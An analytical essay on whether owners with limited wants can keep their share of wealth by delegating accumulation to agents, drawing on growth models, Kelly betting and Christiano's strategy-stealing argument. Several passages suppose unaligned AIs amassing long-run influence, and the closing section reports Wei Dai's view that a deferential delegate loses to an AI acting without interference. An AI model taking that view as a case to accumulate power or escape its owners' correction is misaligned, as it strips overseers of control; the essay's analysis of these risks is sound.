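# Satiable owners who delegate accumulation to growth-seeking agents

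## Satiable owners, growth-seeking agents and what they compete for

Delegated accumulation is the growth of an owner's wealth through decisions that somebody else makes. Landlords have long relied on stewards for this, and universities now employ professional investors. Economists and people who write about advanced AI have taken a new interest in the subject because AI may change both sides of the arrangement. Machines could become better managers than any person, and if they also take over most human work, people will depend much more on what they own and much less on what they earn. This is a problem for people with limited wants, who have little reason to go on accumulating while rivals who always want more do not stop. The question is whether people with limited wants can keep a share of wealth and influence by owning or hiring agents, human or artificial, to accumulate for them.

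A family with $100 million spends $1 million a year and can't think of anything that a second million a year would improve. An equally rich rival spends almost nothing and reinvests all its profits. The family could leave its money in bonds and houses and fall behind, or it could hire an AI manager, a software agent that picks investments, founds companies and negotiates contracts as well as anything the rival could hire.

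Whether the manager solves the family's problem depends on what the family lets it do with the profits. Trammell and Patel (2025) consider nearly the same case in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality in an automated economy. They assume full automation, meaning that machines can replace human labour in all production, so almost all income comes from investments. They also suppose that the best AI advisers make everyone's investment decisions. Under these assumptions, the wealth gap between people who persistently save more and everyone else still widens. A good manager can therefore match the rival's rate of return, but it can't match the rival's saving rate (the fraction of income reinvested rather than spent) unless the family leaves the money invested. Patel, introducing the essay, pictured the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling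 all the galaxies". That forecast assumes that governments do not redistribute heavily, and it gives no date for full automation.

### Wants, wealth and shares

Wants are satiable if a finite amount of resources can meet them fully or almost fully, and insatiable if each further unit of resources still matters, without limit. Diminishing returns alone don't make wants satiable, because the total value someone can get from resources must also have a ceiling. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how rivals with large resources might cooperate, gives a standard example of diminishing returns, a logarithmic scale of value on which going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Someone with that scale gets less from each extra dollar, but each doubling is worth as much as the last, so no fortune ever brings them close to having enough.

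The owner, or principal, is the person or group the wealth is meant to benefit. The delegate, or agent, is the manager, institution or AI system that accumulates wealth on the owner's behalf. The absolute level of the owner's wealth is what it can buy, and the owner's wealth share is its fraction of all the wealth there is. The two can move in opposite directions. If a family's $100 million grows tenfold while the world's wealth grows a hundredfold, the family is ten times richer, but its share falls to a tenth of what it was.

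Ordinary households could end up in this position without doing anything wrong. Trammell and Patel point out that the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and that a cheap house does not help produce computers, robots or energy. Its owner would still have the house, but their share of everything else would shrink.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and he thought that rising output might soon satisfy these. They feel relative needs only if meeting them lifts them above their fellows, and Keynes accepted that these "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general level. A relative need is already a want for a share, so no absolute level of wealth can satisfy it while other people's wealth is growing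 as fast.

Survey evidence suggests that most people are satiable by their own account. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an account of the survey from CUSP, a research centre on sustainable prosperity. In 86% of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less. Between 8% and 39% of respondents, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. They tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence.

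According to CUSP, economists who read the study objected that earlier work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues had shown new wants replacing old ones as incomes rise. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno re-examined the American data behind that claim, which cover 11,865 people over 16 years, and argued that the case for insatiability had rested on highly selective subsets of the data.

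However, people who say their ideal life would take $10 million may revise the figure once they have it. The survey question was also about one's own life, so it provides little evidence about whether people would mind owning a vanishing fraction of the world. The survey does suggest a mixed population, in which some people would stop accumulating and others would not. That is enough for the problem to arise, since the rivals who never stop need only be a minority.

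### Having enough and stopping are different things

A person can run out of things to buy and still want more wealth, and the very rich have long been in this position. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, used press estimates that put Bill Gates's fortune at $40 billion and assumed a return of 10% a year. Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day on perishable goods and services just to stop getting richer. Art, estates and sports teams don't count, because he would still own them. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt kept accumulating wealth even though, when he was the richest man in the world, he thought that someone with $200,000 a year was "as well off as I am" for practical purposes.

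Carroll finds little evidence for the obvious explanation that such people save for their children. Among the richest 1% of households in a 1992 American survey, 2% named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. Essentially none of the wealthy, elderly and childless respondents reported spending more than their income, though the survey included few such people.

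His alternative is a model in which people value wealth itself alongside consumption. A person with lifetime wealth $w$ chooses consumption $c$ to maximise $u(c) + v(w-c)$, where

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}, \qquad v(x)=\frac{(x+\gamma)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

If $\rho$ is larger than $\alpha$, the value of extra consumption fades faster than the value of extra wealth. Carroll's worked example sets $\rho=2$ and $\alpha=\gamma=1$. The value of consumption is then $-1/c$, which can never rise above zero however much the person consumes, so that part of the person's wants is satiable. The value of leftover wealth takes the logarithmic form $\ln(x+1)$ and has no ceiling. The person consumes up to the point where an extra unit is worth the same either way, $c^{-2}=(w-c+1)^{-1}$, and so

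$$c=\frac{-1+\sqrt{1+4(1+w)}}{2}.$$

In this model, a person with wealth of 1 or less (the units are arbitrary) spends everything. A person with wealth of 10 keeps about 71% unspent, a person with 100 keeps about 90%, and the unspent share approaches 100% as wealth grows. Near-satiation in consumption therefore leads to *more* saving, provided the person values some other use of wealth and that value fades more slowly.

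Without the proviso, a person whose consumption wants are met has no reason to prefer a larger fortune to a smaller one. Carroll's evidence that the proviso holds comes from people who are already very rich. That group probably over-represents people who kept accumulating, since those who were satisfied with $10 million and stopped there don't appear on lists of billionaires. However, people's stated limits are not always reliable. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson each promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth, and both carried on past it.

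Carroll argues that power, status, philanthropy and the pleasure of doing a job well all lead to much the same saving behaviour, so an economist can model them alike. These motives look less alike when the owner delegates. An owner who is saving for a future foundation loses nothing by having someone else do the work. Hunt, who called money "just a way of keeping score", would have had little use for a manager who made the money for him. Someone who wants wealth for the control it brings must give up some of that control to delegate.

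### Labour, values and the things valued

The hope that a satisfied owner can rely on a delegate depends on separating doing the work from deciding what the work is for, though the two usually go together. In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, distinguished between labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things valued. In his example, a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. In most of today's economy, the same person fills all three roles, because workers labour for their own welfare.

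Carlsmith thinks that human labour will eventually lose to machine labour in almost every kind of work, but this doesn't mean that human values will lose too. A person might have an AI assistant that earns money, provides protection and hands over the proceeds for them to spend on whatever they care about. The owner doesn't need to be competitive as long as the assistant is.

Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that values and competence can be separated so cleanly. Even if they can, the owner may face two handicaps. Getting an AI system to pursue the owner's values at all may take extra resources, and those values may rule out strategies that a rival can use, such as lying and theft. The strategy-stealing assumption is the more optimistic view that people can copy any rival's way of gaining long-run influence and use what they gain for their own purposes.

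### Why a satisfied owner might still want a share

Wealth that keeps an owner safe today may not do so beside a neighbour a thousand times richer, who can afford more lawyers, lobbyists and weapons. Some goods are also in fixed supply, so their price depends on what others can pay. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the world's most beautiful beach until a family that has gone there every summer can no longer afford the visit with its old fortune. Influence over the long-run future may also depend on an owner's share of resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects beside much more capable AI, adds that matter may decay and black holes evaporate over very long periods, so a small allotment of cosmic resources would dwindle and limit how long its owners can live. Moral aims can also give an owner reason to want more. A person who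 needs little, but who thinks it good that more people should exist and flourish, can use any quantity of resources. None of this matters to an owner who cares only about present comfort, and some writers hold that a shrinking human share is acceptable as long as the absolute level is high.

### The vehicles, and how they fail

Owners can delegate to fund managers, who invest pooled money, or to trustees, who hold property for named beneficiaries under fixed terms. Shareholders in a company delegate the running of the business to directors and executives. A public fund invests for a whole population. An AI agent could act directly on an owner's instructions, or it could be the manager within any of these other arrangements.

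Keynes gives a long-running example of the company. Queen Elizabeth I invested about £40,000 of her share of Francis Drake's plunder in the Levant Company, whose profits helped to found the East India Company. By 1930 Britain's foreign investments stood at about £4 billion, roughly what Keynes reckoned the original sum would have become at 3¼% a year. The investments earned about 6½%, but the British brought half of the income home and enjoyed it, and left the other half abroad to grow.

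That choice about the income is one place where delegation can fail, because the owner may stop reinvesting. Even a loyal and brilliant AI manager can't compound profits that the family's grandchildren withdraw every year. Growth models show what follows from different saving rates. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a number of them and finds that automating production fully would raise the growth rate dramatically and lower labour's share of income. Because these models generally assume how people save, historical records are also needed. Those of landowners, dynasties and states living on rents show how heirs with every opportunity to reinvest actually behaved.

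A delegate may also serve the owner faithfully, reinvest everything and still be outcompeted. It might fall behind simply because it has less to invest. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, and they note that fast-growing private firms are often open only to large investors. A delegate might also fall behind because the owner's rules forbid the most profitable strategies. Strategic arguments address whether such handicaps must exist, and the records of trusts, endowments and public funds give some idea of how large they are, at least when human managers compete with other human managers.

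The delegate may also stop serving the owner. It may charge too much, favour itself, or drift over the years towards aims the owner never had. Economists' agency models describe what an owner loses when a delegate has different interests or knows more, and the records of long-lived funds contain real cases. For artificial delegates, the most direct evidence comes from recent, mostly short tests of AI agents that handle money. Ownership law determines whether an owner who notices the problem can dismiss the delegate and recover the property.

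These failures can look the same from the outside because each reduces the family's share. The size of the reduction depends on whether the loss recurs. A manager who takes 1% of the fortune once leaves the family permanently 1% behind its rival, but a manager whose investments grow one percentage point a year more slowly than the rival's halves the family's relative wealth about every seventy years.

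## What growth models say about owners with limited wants

Spending can cost an owner a share of wealth once or year after year, depending on how it responds when the fortune grows. Suppose that two people each start with wealth $W_0$ and earn the same return $r$. The rival spends nothing. The owner spends a fixed amount $C$ every year and reinvests everything else, so the owner's wealth $W$ grows by $rW-C$ a year. What follows is ordinary compound-interest arithmetic and rests on no published model. After $t$ years the owner has

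$$W(t)=\frac{C}{r}+\left(W_0-\frac{C}{r}\right)e^{rt},$$

and the rival has $W_0e^{rt}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the owner's relative wealth:

$$\frac{W(t)}{W_0e^{rt}}=1-\frac{C}{rW_0}\left(1-e^{-rt}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;1-\frac{C}{rW_0}.$$

With $W_0=100$, $C=4$ and $r=10\%$, the ratio of the owner's wealth to the rival's starts at 1 and settles at 0.6. A fund of 40 that earns 10% pays out 4 a year forever, so the owner has in effect set aside 40 at the start, and the other 60 grows as fast as the rival's money. If the two own all the wealth there is, the owner's share falls from 50% and levels off at 37.5%.

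An owner who spends 4% of current wealth each year also spends 4 in the first year, but that spending grows with the owner's wealth. The owner's wealth grows at 6% a year while the rival's grows at 10%, so the owner has half the rival's wealth after 17 years and a quarter after 35. After a century the owner has less than 2% of the rival's wealth.

Limited wants are therefore less of a handicap than they look, as long as they stay limited and the owner reinvests the rest. The owner with fixed spending saves 60% of income in the first year. Thirty years later the fortune is about 1,245, spending is still 4, and the owner saves about 97% of income without any sacrifice. The family with $100 million that spends $1 million a year would do better still. At a 10% return, it would end up with 90% of the wealth of a rival with the same starting fortune who spends nothing.

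The result depends heavily on the return. At 3%, the owner who starts with 100 and spends 4 a year spends more than the income from the start and runs out of money after 46 years. At 5%, the owner's wealth settles at a fifth of the rival's, and at 40%, it settles at nine tenths. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. If they are right, fixed wants will take up a much smaller share of a fortune than they do now. Growing families have the opposite effect: if the number of heirs rises by 2% a year and each has the same fixed wants, the family's wealth in the 10% example settles at 0.5 of the rival's instead of 0.6.

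### When the wanted things become scarce

A fixed set of wants doesn't guarantee a fixed bill. Accumulators may bid up the price of land, energy or anything else that nobody can produce more of. If the cost of the owner's basket rises at rate $g$, the limit becomes

$$1-\frac{C}{(r-g)W_0}.$$

With the same numbers and costs rising at $g=5\%$ a year, the owner ends up with 0.2 of the rival's wealth. At $g=6\%$, spending stays at exactly 4% of the owner's wealth forever, so the owner falls behind as steadily as someone who chose to spend 4% a year. The owner is eventually ruined if $g$ exceeds 6%, which is well below $r$. At $g=8\%$, the money lasts about 35 years.

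The owner's wealth as a fraction of the rival's, with a 10% return:

| Years | Spends 4 a year | Spends 4 at first, with costs rising 5% a year | Spends 4% of wealth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

Trammell and Patel put the share of global income that goes to owners of natural resources at around 5% and see few signs that it is rising, though they expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Even if land always earns the same fraction of income, the rent on an acre rises as fast as total income, because nobody can make more land. In an economy of people who reinvest nearly everything, total income grows at almost the rate of return, $r$, so $g$ is close to $r$ for a tenant who insists on keeping the same acre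 forever.

Most of a family's wants are not like that acre. If 3 of the 4 units go on things that machines can produce at constant cost, and 1 goes on a scarce good whose price rises by 5% a year, the limit is 0.5. The owner could also buy the scarce good at the start. If its price already reflects the expected rise in rents, buying costs 20 units of wealth, the same as renting for ever, but it protects the owner if rents rise faster than expected.

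### Patience and the Ramsey conjecture

The arithmetic so far assumes how people spend. Growth theorists usually derive spending from what people want, and the founding paper of that tradition, Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), models people whose wants can be satisfied. Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought that economic causes alone could never raise enjoyment beyond some finite rate, and he called the highest rate a community could obtain Bliss. A community might reach Bliss with a certain amount of capital or only approach it, and Ramsey argued that it should save enough to do whichever was possible.

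Leaving aside variations in labour, his rule for how fast to save is

$$\text{saving}\times u(x)=B-U(x),$$

where $x$ is consumption, $U(x)$ the enjoyment it gives, $u(x)$ the enjoyment from one more pound, and $B$ is Bliss. Ramsey's illustration has a family with an income of £500 a year and puts Bliss at £5,000 a year, with a utility of 8. If the family spends £200, its utility is 3, so it falls short of Bliss by 5. Another pound of spending at that level would add about 1/60. The rule balances if the family saves the other £300, since 300 times 1/60 is 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

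In this theory people save because they are not yet satisfied. Once they reach Bliss, the right-hand side of the rule is zero and they stop saving. Ramsey's main argument also weights present and future enjoyment equally. Near the end of the paper he let people discount the future at different rates and conjectured that society would then divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

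Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, was the first to prove a precise version, half a century later. Becker added the condition that no household can have negative capital, and showed that the economy then has just one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Suppose one household needs a return of 3% a year to make waiting worthwhile and everyone else needs 4%. As capital accumulates alongside a fixed number of workers, the return falls. Once it drops below 4%, the less patient households would rather consume their capital than keep it, while the patient one goes on buying. The return settles at 3%, too low for anyone else to want to hold wealth. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point would lead to the same division, only more slowly.

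Becker's proof describes the steady state but doesn't show whether the economy reaches it. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does if households adjust their spending continuously, as in Ramsey's original set-up. Whatever the starting distribution, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. But in models where households decide period by period, economists have found examples in which the capital stock cycles or moves chaotically, one in which impatient households keep regaining some capital, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

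Mitra and Sorger assume that more consumption is always at least slightly better, so nobody in their economy is ever completely satisfied. But they don't assume that enjoyment can rise without limit. In an economy that eventually stops growing, patience determines who ends up with the capital, even when some people's wants are limited. A household whose enjoyment approaches a ceiling can end up with all the capital if it is the most patient, leaving slightly less patient households, even those with insatiable wants, with only their wages.

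Less patient owners may also keep some capital if new people keep arriving. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy where population growth brings in newcomers who own nothing and whom existing households don't take into account. When machines and workers are substitutes, the economy has a single stationary state per head, in which either the most patient own everything or others hold some capital too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. Less patient people can likely keep capital because newcomers arrive without any, which keeps it scarce enough that its return still attracts the moderately patient. However, a per-head average in a growing population is a poor guide to the wealth of any single old family, whose share might still shrink while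 newcomers build up theirs.

### What a good manager can and can't supply

Investors also differ in how well they judge what their investments will earn, and a skilled manager should help most with this. Economists have long argued that markets move wealth towards people who judge well, much as natural selection favours the fit. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey what economists have proved about this idea, including their own results from 1992 and 2006.

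The 2006 result applies to an economy that is bounded, meaning that total output never exceeds some ceiling, and that has complete markets, so people can trade claims on every possible future event. For the simplest case, in which each period's outcome is an independent draw with the same odds, investor $i$ has the survival index

$$s_i=\log\beta_i-\sum_s p_s\log\frac{p_s}{q^i_s}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the weight the investor gives to next period's enjoyment relative to this period's, $p_s$ is the true probability of outcome $s$, and $q^i_s$ is the probability the investor assigns to it. The first term measures patience. The second is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing.

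Suppose a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and an investor believes the chance is 60%. The error lowers the investor's index by 0.020, about as much as two extra percentage points of impatience per period. An investor with this error and $\beta=0.99$ scores about −0.030, while an investor with perfect information and $\beta=0.96$ scores −0.041 and loses nearly everything. An AI manager could reduce the error term to zero for every client, but the client's own impatience would remain.

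When markets are incomplete, better information can fail to help an investor, even against someone equally patient. Blume and Easley give an example in which two investors buy a single asset. One correctly expects it to double in value, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the better-informed investor has no way to bet against it. Their shares of combined wealth are equal at first, but by the tenth date the better-informed investor's share has fallen to about 2.5%. An owner whose manager gives an honest, unexciting forecast could lose wealth share in the same way.

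The survival index doesn't include risk aversion, because in a bounded economy nobody can consume more than the ceiling, so an extra unit of consumption is always worth at least some minimum amount to everyone. An impatient or misinformed investor can therefore come to value an extra unit infinitely more than somebody else does only if that investor's consumption shrinks towards zero. Risk aversion, or how strongly a person's enjoyment levels off, affects how fast this decline happens but not who declines.

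When the economy grows without limit, the minimum disappears and the shape of people's wants starts to affect who survives. Blume and Easley consider a case where output grows at a constant rate and enjoyment of consumption $c$ is $c^{\delta}/\delta$, with $\delta$ below 1. The survival index then gains an extra term, $\delta$ multiplied by the growth rate. People with a negative $\delta$ are satiable, because their enjoyment has a ceiling, and faster growth lowers their survival index.

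Ramsey's equations show how large the effect can be. A household that plans its consumption well lets the value of an extra unit fall each year by the difference between the return and its rate of impatience. Suppose two households both earn a return of 10% and have an impatience of 2%, so this value should fall by 8% a year for each. The first has logarithmic wants, which have no ceiling, and must consume 8% more every year. The second has the satiable function in Carroll's example, $-1/c$, and needs to consume only 4% more, because the value of an extra unit falls faster as its consumption rises. Each household's wealth grows at the same rate as its consumption, so the satiable household's wealth relative to the other's halves about every 17 years.

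The satiable person spends 6% of wealth a year and the other person only 2%. Extra consumption in a much richer future is worth so little to the satiable person that it makes sense to enjoy more of the money now. In someone who cares only about consumption, near-satiation therefore raises spending today, and the resulting loss compounds. The owner whose spending is fixed at 4 behaves quite differently, and planning for future consumption would not lead anyone to behave that way.

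### The Kelly rule and the price of caution

The investors in the models so far plan ahead and can adjust both how much they save and what they buy. A cautious planner who earns less on safe investments may save more to compensate. Many real owners, and the managers they instruct, instead follow a fixed rule such as "reinvest everything and keep a quarter in shares". When investors with fixed rules compete and all save the same fraction, the cautious ones grow their wealth more slowly and don't make up for it by saving more, so attitudes to risk matter again.

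Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain their 1992 result that if one trader's rule gives a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than any other, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader has such a rule if they save at the highest rate in the market and spread their investments across outcomes in proportion to the true probabilities. This is a version of the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956 for repeated bets at fixed odds and which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A perfectly rational investor with different tastes can lose to someone who follows the winning rule for no good reason.

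A standard textbook case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a risky asset returns 5% a year more than a safe one on average, with a volatility of 20%. If an investor keeps a fraction $f$ of wealth in the risky asset and continually rebalances, wealth grows in the long run faster than the safe return by

$$0.05f-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.20)^2f^2.$$

The growth advantage is highest at $f=1.25$, which means borrowing an amount equal to a quarter of one's wealth to buy more of the risky asset. It is then 3.125 points a year, compared with 1.125 points for an investor with only 25% in the risky asset. Because of this 2-point gap, the cautious investor's relative wealth typically halves every 35 years, even if neither investor spends anything.

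Taking more risk than the Kelly rule specifies is no better. An investor with 225% of wealth in the risky asset also gets a growth advantage of only 1.125 points. The average outcome across many such investors still rises faster than the average across Kelly investors, because a few enormous fortunes pull it up while most of the investors do poorly. So a delegate whom the owner judges by expected returns could take far too much risk, even with the best intentions.

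The cautious portfolio is a natural choice for people with limited wants, since a large loss would hurt them and a large gain would add little. Someone with the $-1/c$ function would put 62.5% in the risky asset. Their wealth would grow about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the maximum, so it would halve relative to a growth-maximizing investor's every 89 years. An owner could try to avoid this by keeping enough in safe assets to pay for all future spending and investing the rest by the Kelly rule. The cost is then a one-off, but it can be large. If safe assets pay 5%, spending 4 a year forever ties up 80 of the original 100.

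### Who ends up with the capital under full automation

Trammell and Patel combine these ideas in their December 2025 essay. They begin with an old explanation of why accumulation by the rich has not made inequality grow without limit. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and the wages of the people who use it rise. If machines can do everything that workers do, extra capital no longer needs workers to use it, and this limit on inequality disappears.

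The essay argues that inequality would settle at a very high level if everyone saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, but would keep widening if some people persistently saved more. It predicts that the world's capital will go to those who start out richest, are the most patient (or save as if they were), follow the Kelly rule most closely when investing, and can best commit themselves and their heirs to continuing. Its formal claim about investing is that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and at least some people roughly follow the Kelly rule, the probability that those people own 99% of the world, or any other share below 100%, approaches 1 over time.

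New entrepreneurs and heirs who squander their capital have both broken up fortunes in the past, but these threats would weaken. New entrepreneurs would no longer displace old money if they were AI systems that existing owners could buy and bequeath. A family that squandered its capital couldn't rebuild it from wages, so if it spent half its fortune in a single splurge, the loss would be permanent, though the family wouldn't fall any further behind afterwards. Trammell and Patel think that owners will respond by binding their descendants more tightly, for example through trusts.

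Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied in January that the essay jumps to an extreme case. He argues that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital grows without bound. Unbounded growth requires the return on new capital to exceed depreciation plus savers' impatience at every future level of wealth. But the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year. If savers need another 3% to be willing to wait, capital has to return 33% a year for ever. If the return ever drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital and the rest to workers.

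This is a serious objection to the claim about wages, but it is less reassuring about who will own the capital. In Albrecht's benchmark, all households are equally impatient. If they differ, his economy with a finite stock of capital is the one Becker studied, where the most patient household ends up owning all of it. So the most patient would end up with the capital whichever side is right about growth. In Albrecht's version, though, everyone else would still have wages. Patient people with limited wants would also fare better, because their satiability doesn't put them at a disadvantage in an economy that stops growing.

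Not every satisfied owner would do well in Albrecht's economy, however. The 10% return in the opening example can't last there, because rivals who keep reinvesting push returns down for everybody. If the return settles at 3%, an owner with a fortune of 100, no wages and spending of 4 a year steadily uses up the fortune. In a faster-growing world, the same owner would have kept a large share forever.

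### Why would anyone reinvest the surplus?

All these models take the willingness to go on saving as given. Ramsey assumed that the same motives would always govern accumulation, so that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. Becker, and Mitra and Sorger, give each household a fixed rate of impatience. Albrecht also keeps impatience constant as people get richer, but warns that this assumption may be false. If the rich became more patient, they would accept ever lower returns and accumulate more. In models where they become less patient, wealth tends to spread out instead. Trammell and Patel note that the rich have historically saved more than the poor, but decline to explain why, since any persistent difference is enough for their argument. They doubt that the main cause is the poor's need to spend on necessities, because saving keeps rising with income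 even among the richest.

The missing explanation is the central problem for people with limited wants. The owner who settled at 0.6 needed only 40 of the original 100 to pay for every future want. The other 60, which kept pace with the rival, was money the owner had no use for. The same holds for the family that settled at 0.9. People whose wants are easier to satisfy could keep more of their share, but their own consumption gives them less reason to do so.

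Companies face a similar difficulty. The economists Dutta and Radner (1999, described by Blume and Easley) studied firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends, counting later dividends for less. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a run of losses will almost certainly bankrupt it eventually. Firms that pay out less have some chance of lasting forever, and after a long time they make up nearly all the survivors. A manager who perfectly serves the owners' wish for income may therefore make the firm's eventual failure almost certain.

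An owner who doesn't value wealth for its own sake, and who has no larger moral aims or wish for influence, is indifferent to what happens to the surplus. Such an owner may let a manager reinvest it for centuries, since that takes nothing from the owner. But the owner also has no reason to refuse a charity with a good case or a cousin who wants a yacht, and each gift permanently lowers the owner's share of wealth.

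## Whether a loyal delegate can match any rival

Suppose the owner leaves the surplus invested and the delegate wants nothing for itself. The owner can still fall behind if the rival has ways of gaining wealth and influence that the delegate can't use. The best-known argument that a loyal delegate can keep up with any rival comes from the debate about advanced AI.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

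In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which people control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI (one with goals nobody intended) controls the other 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should expect to end up with as much as the AI, and together they should keep 99%.

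Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, $n$ players each choose an action, and the rules divide one unit of power among them. The game is symmetric, so if players trade actions, they also trade shares. Facts that nobody knows may affect the division, but they favour no player. Taylor showed that, for any whole number $k$ above 1, a coalition that contains at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players and knows how its opponents pick their actions can secure at least $(k-1)/k$ of the power on average.

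The coalition forms $k-1$ groups, each the size of the opposition. Each group chooses its actions by the same method as the opposition but makes its own random draws. The opposition is then one of $k$ groups with identical prospects, so it can't expect more than $1/k$. With $k=100$, this is 99 human groups against one AI. The coalition doesn't have to discover the unknown facts, and it needs no more coordination than its opponents have, because people only have to act together within their own group.

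The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players qualifies only for $k=2$, which guarantees half the power, and a reader of Taylor's post pointed out that it may get no more than that. Suppose five people start with a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group shares the money. If two of the players work together and choose different colours, the other three lose at least 50 cents between them, whatever they choose, so their share of the money falls from 60% to 50% at best.

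Minorities get no general guarantee. Taylor also described a game in which any majority can take almost everything. The family with $100 million could match one equally rich rival in a symmetric contest, but against the rest of the world it is a tiny minority. Satiable people as a group might be better placed, since most respondents in the 33-country survey said a limited sum would be enough, but a majority of people may not own most of the resources.

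### Flexible influence

Real owners can't simply trade places with their rivals. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on things like location, so a coalition would have to copy its opponents' way of turning circumstances into resources, and it isn't obvious how to do that. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. He specifies "flexible" because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later.

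The usual example of an unaligned AI is a paperclip maximiser, whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into paperclips. It may spend centuries acquiring mines, factories and computers before it makes many paperclips. An owner's delegate could acquire the same things and then ask the owner what to do with them.

Christiano thinks the assumption works best for money, where the delegate can do what the rival's AI does and pay the profits into a different account. It works less well for strategies that rely on allies. Someone who prefers to work with people of similar values gains more if those values are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the other way round. In a parliament with obscure rules, some manoeuvres may help only one set of values.

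The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano likewise expects the delegate to find good strategies using the same methods as the rival, without having to watch the rival. If it had to watch, it would often copy too late, for example against a rival who shoots first. But a delegate that works out the advantage of shooting first can't use it if the owner forbids it to do so.

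*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on how people might lose out to AI systems, describes two other obstacles. People may fail to understand a rival's strategy or be unable to carry it out, just as a human Go player can't search through as many moves as a computer. A delegate as capable as the rival's AI would remove most of these difficulties, but a weaker one would not.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is good enough to act on. The median was 28%, and only four answers were above 50%. The poll was too small and self-selected to settle whether the assumption is good enough, but it does show that Christiano's conclusion was a minority view even among people who took the idea seriously.

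### When the owner cares less about the long run

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption might fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not know how to build an AI that does what they want, a problem that a loyal delegate doesn't have. His last item, that people care about many things besides long-run influence, applies more directly to satisfied owners. If an AI with 1% of the resources devotes everything to the future and the people with 99% devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

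Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, because whatever people do devote to the future competes on equal terms from then on. He adds that a majority might recover the loss by taxing savers.

The loss occurs only once if people set money aside for the future and then leave it alone, as the owner with fixed spending in effect did. Wei Dai, who debated the essay with Christiano in the comments, warned that the loss might recur if people's values are inconsistent over time. For example, an owner might resolve each year to leave the money alone but spend some of it before the year ends.

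Christiano worried more about owners who give their resources to the wrong recipient than about owners who drop out of the competition. Suppose an owner has 50% of all wealth, a dangerous rival has 10% and everyone else has 40%. If the owner uses up the whole fortune on pleasures, the rival holds 20% of what remains. If the owner gives the fortune to the rival, perhaps because its project sounds worthwhile, the rival holds 60%. Owners with no use for their surplus are especially likely to make this mistake because they have little reason to examine the recipient closely.

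### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai called the idea of a one-time advantage "too glib". If people would care much more about the long run after proper reflection, even a single loss could deprive them of much of what they would come to value. He also doubted that a deferential delegate could compete, because owners make many strategic mistakes, and a delegate that goes along with them will lose to an AI that plans for the long term without interference.

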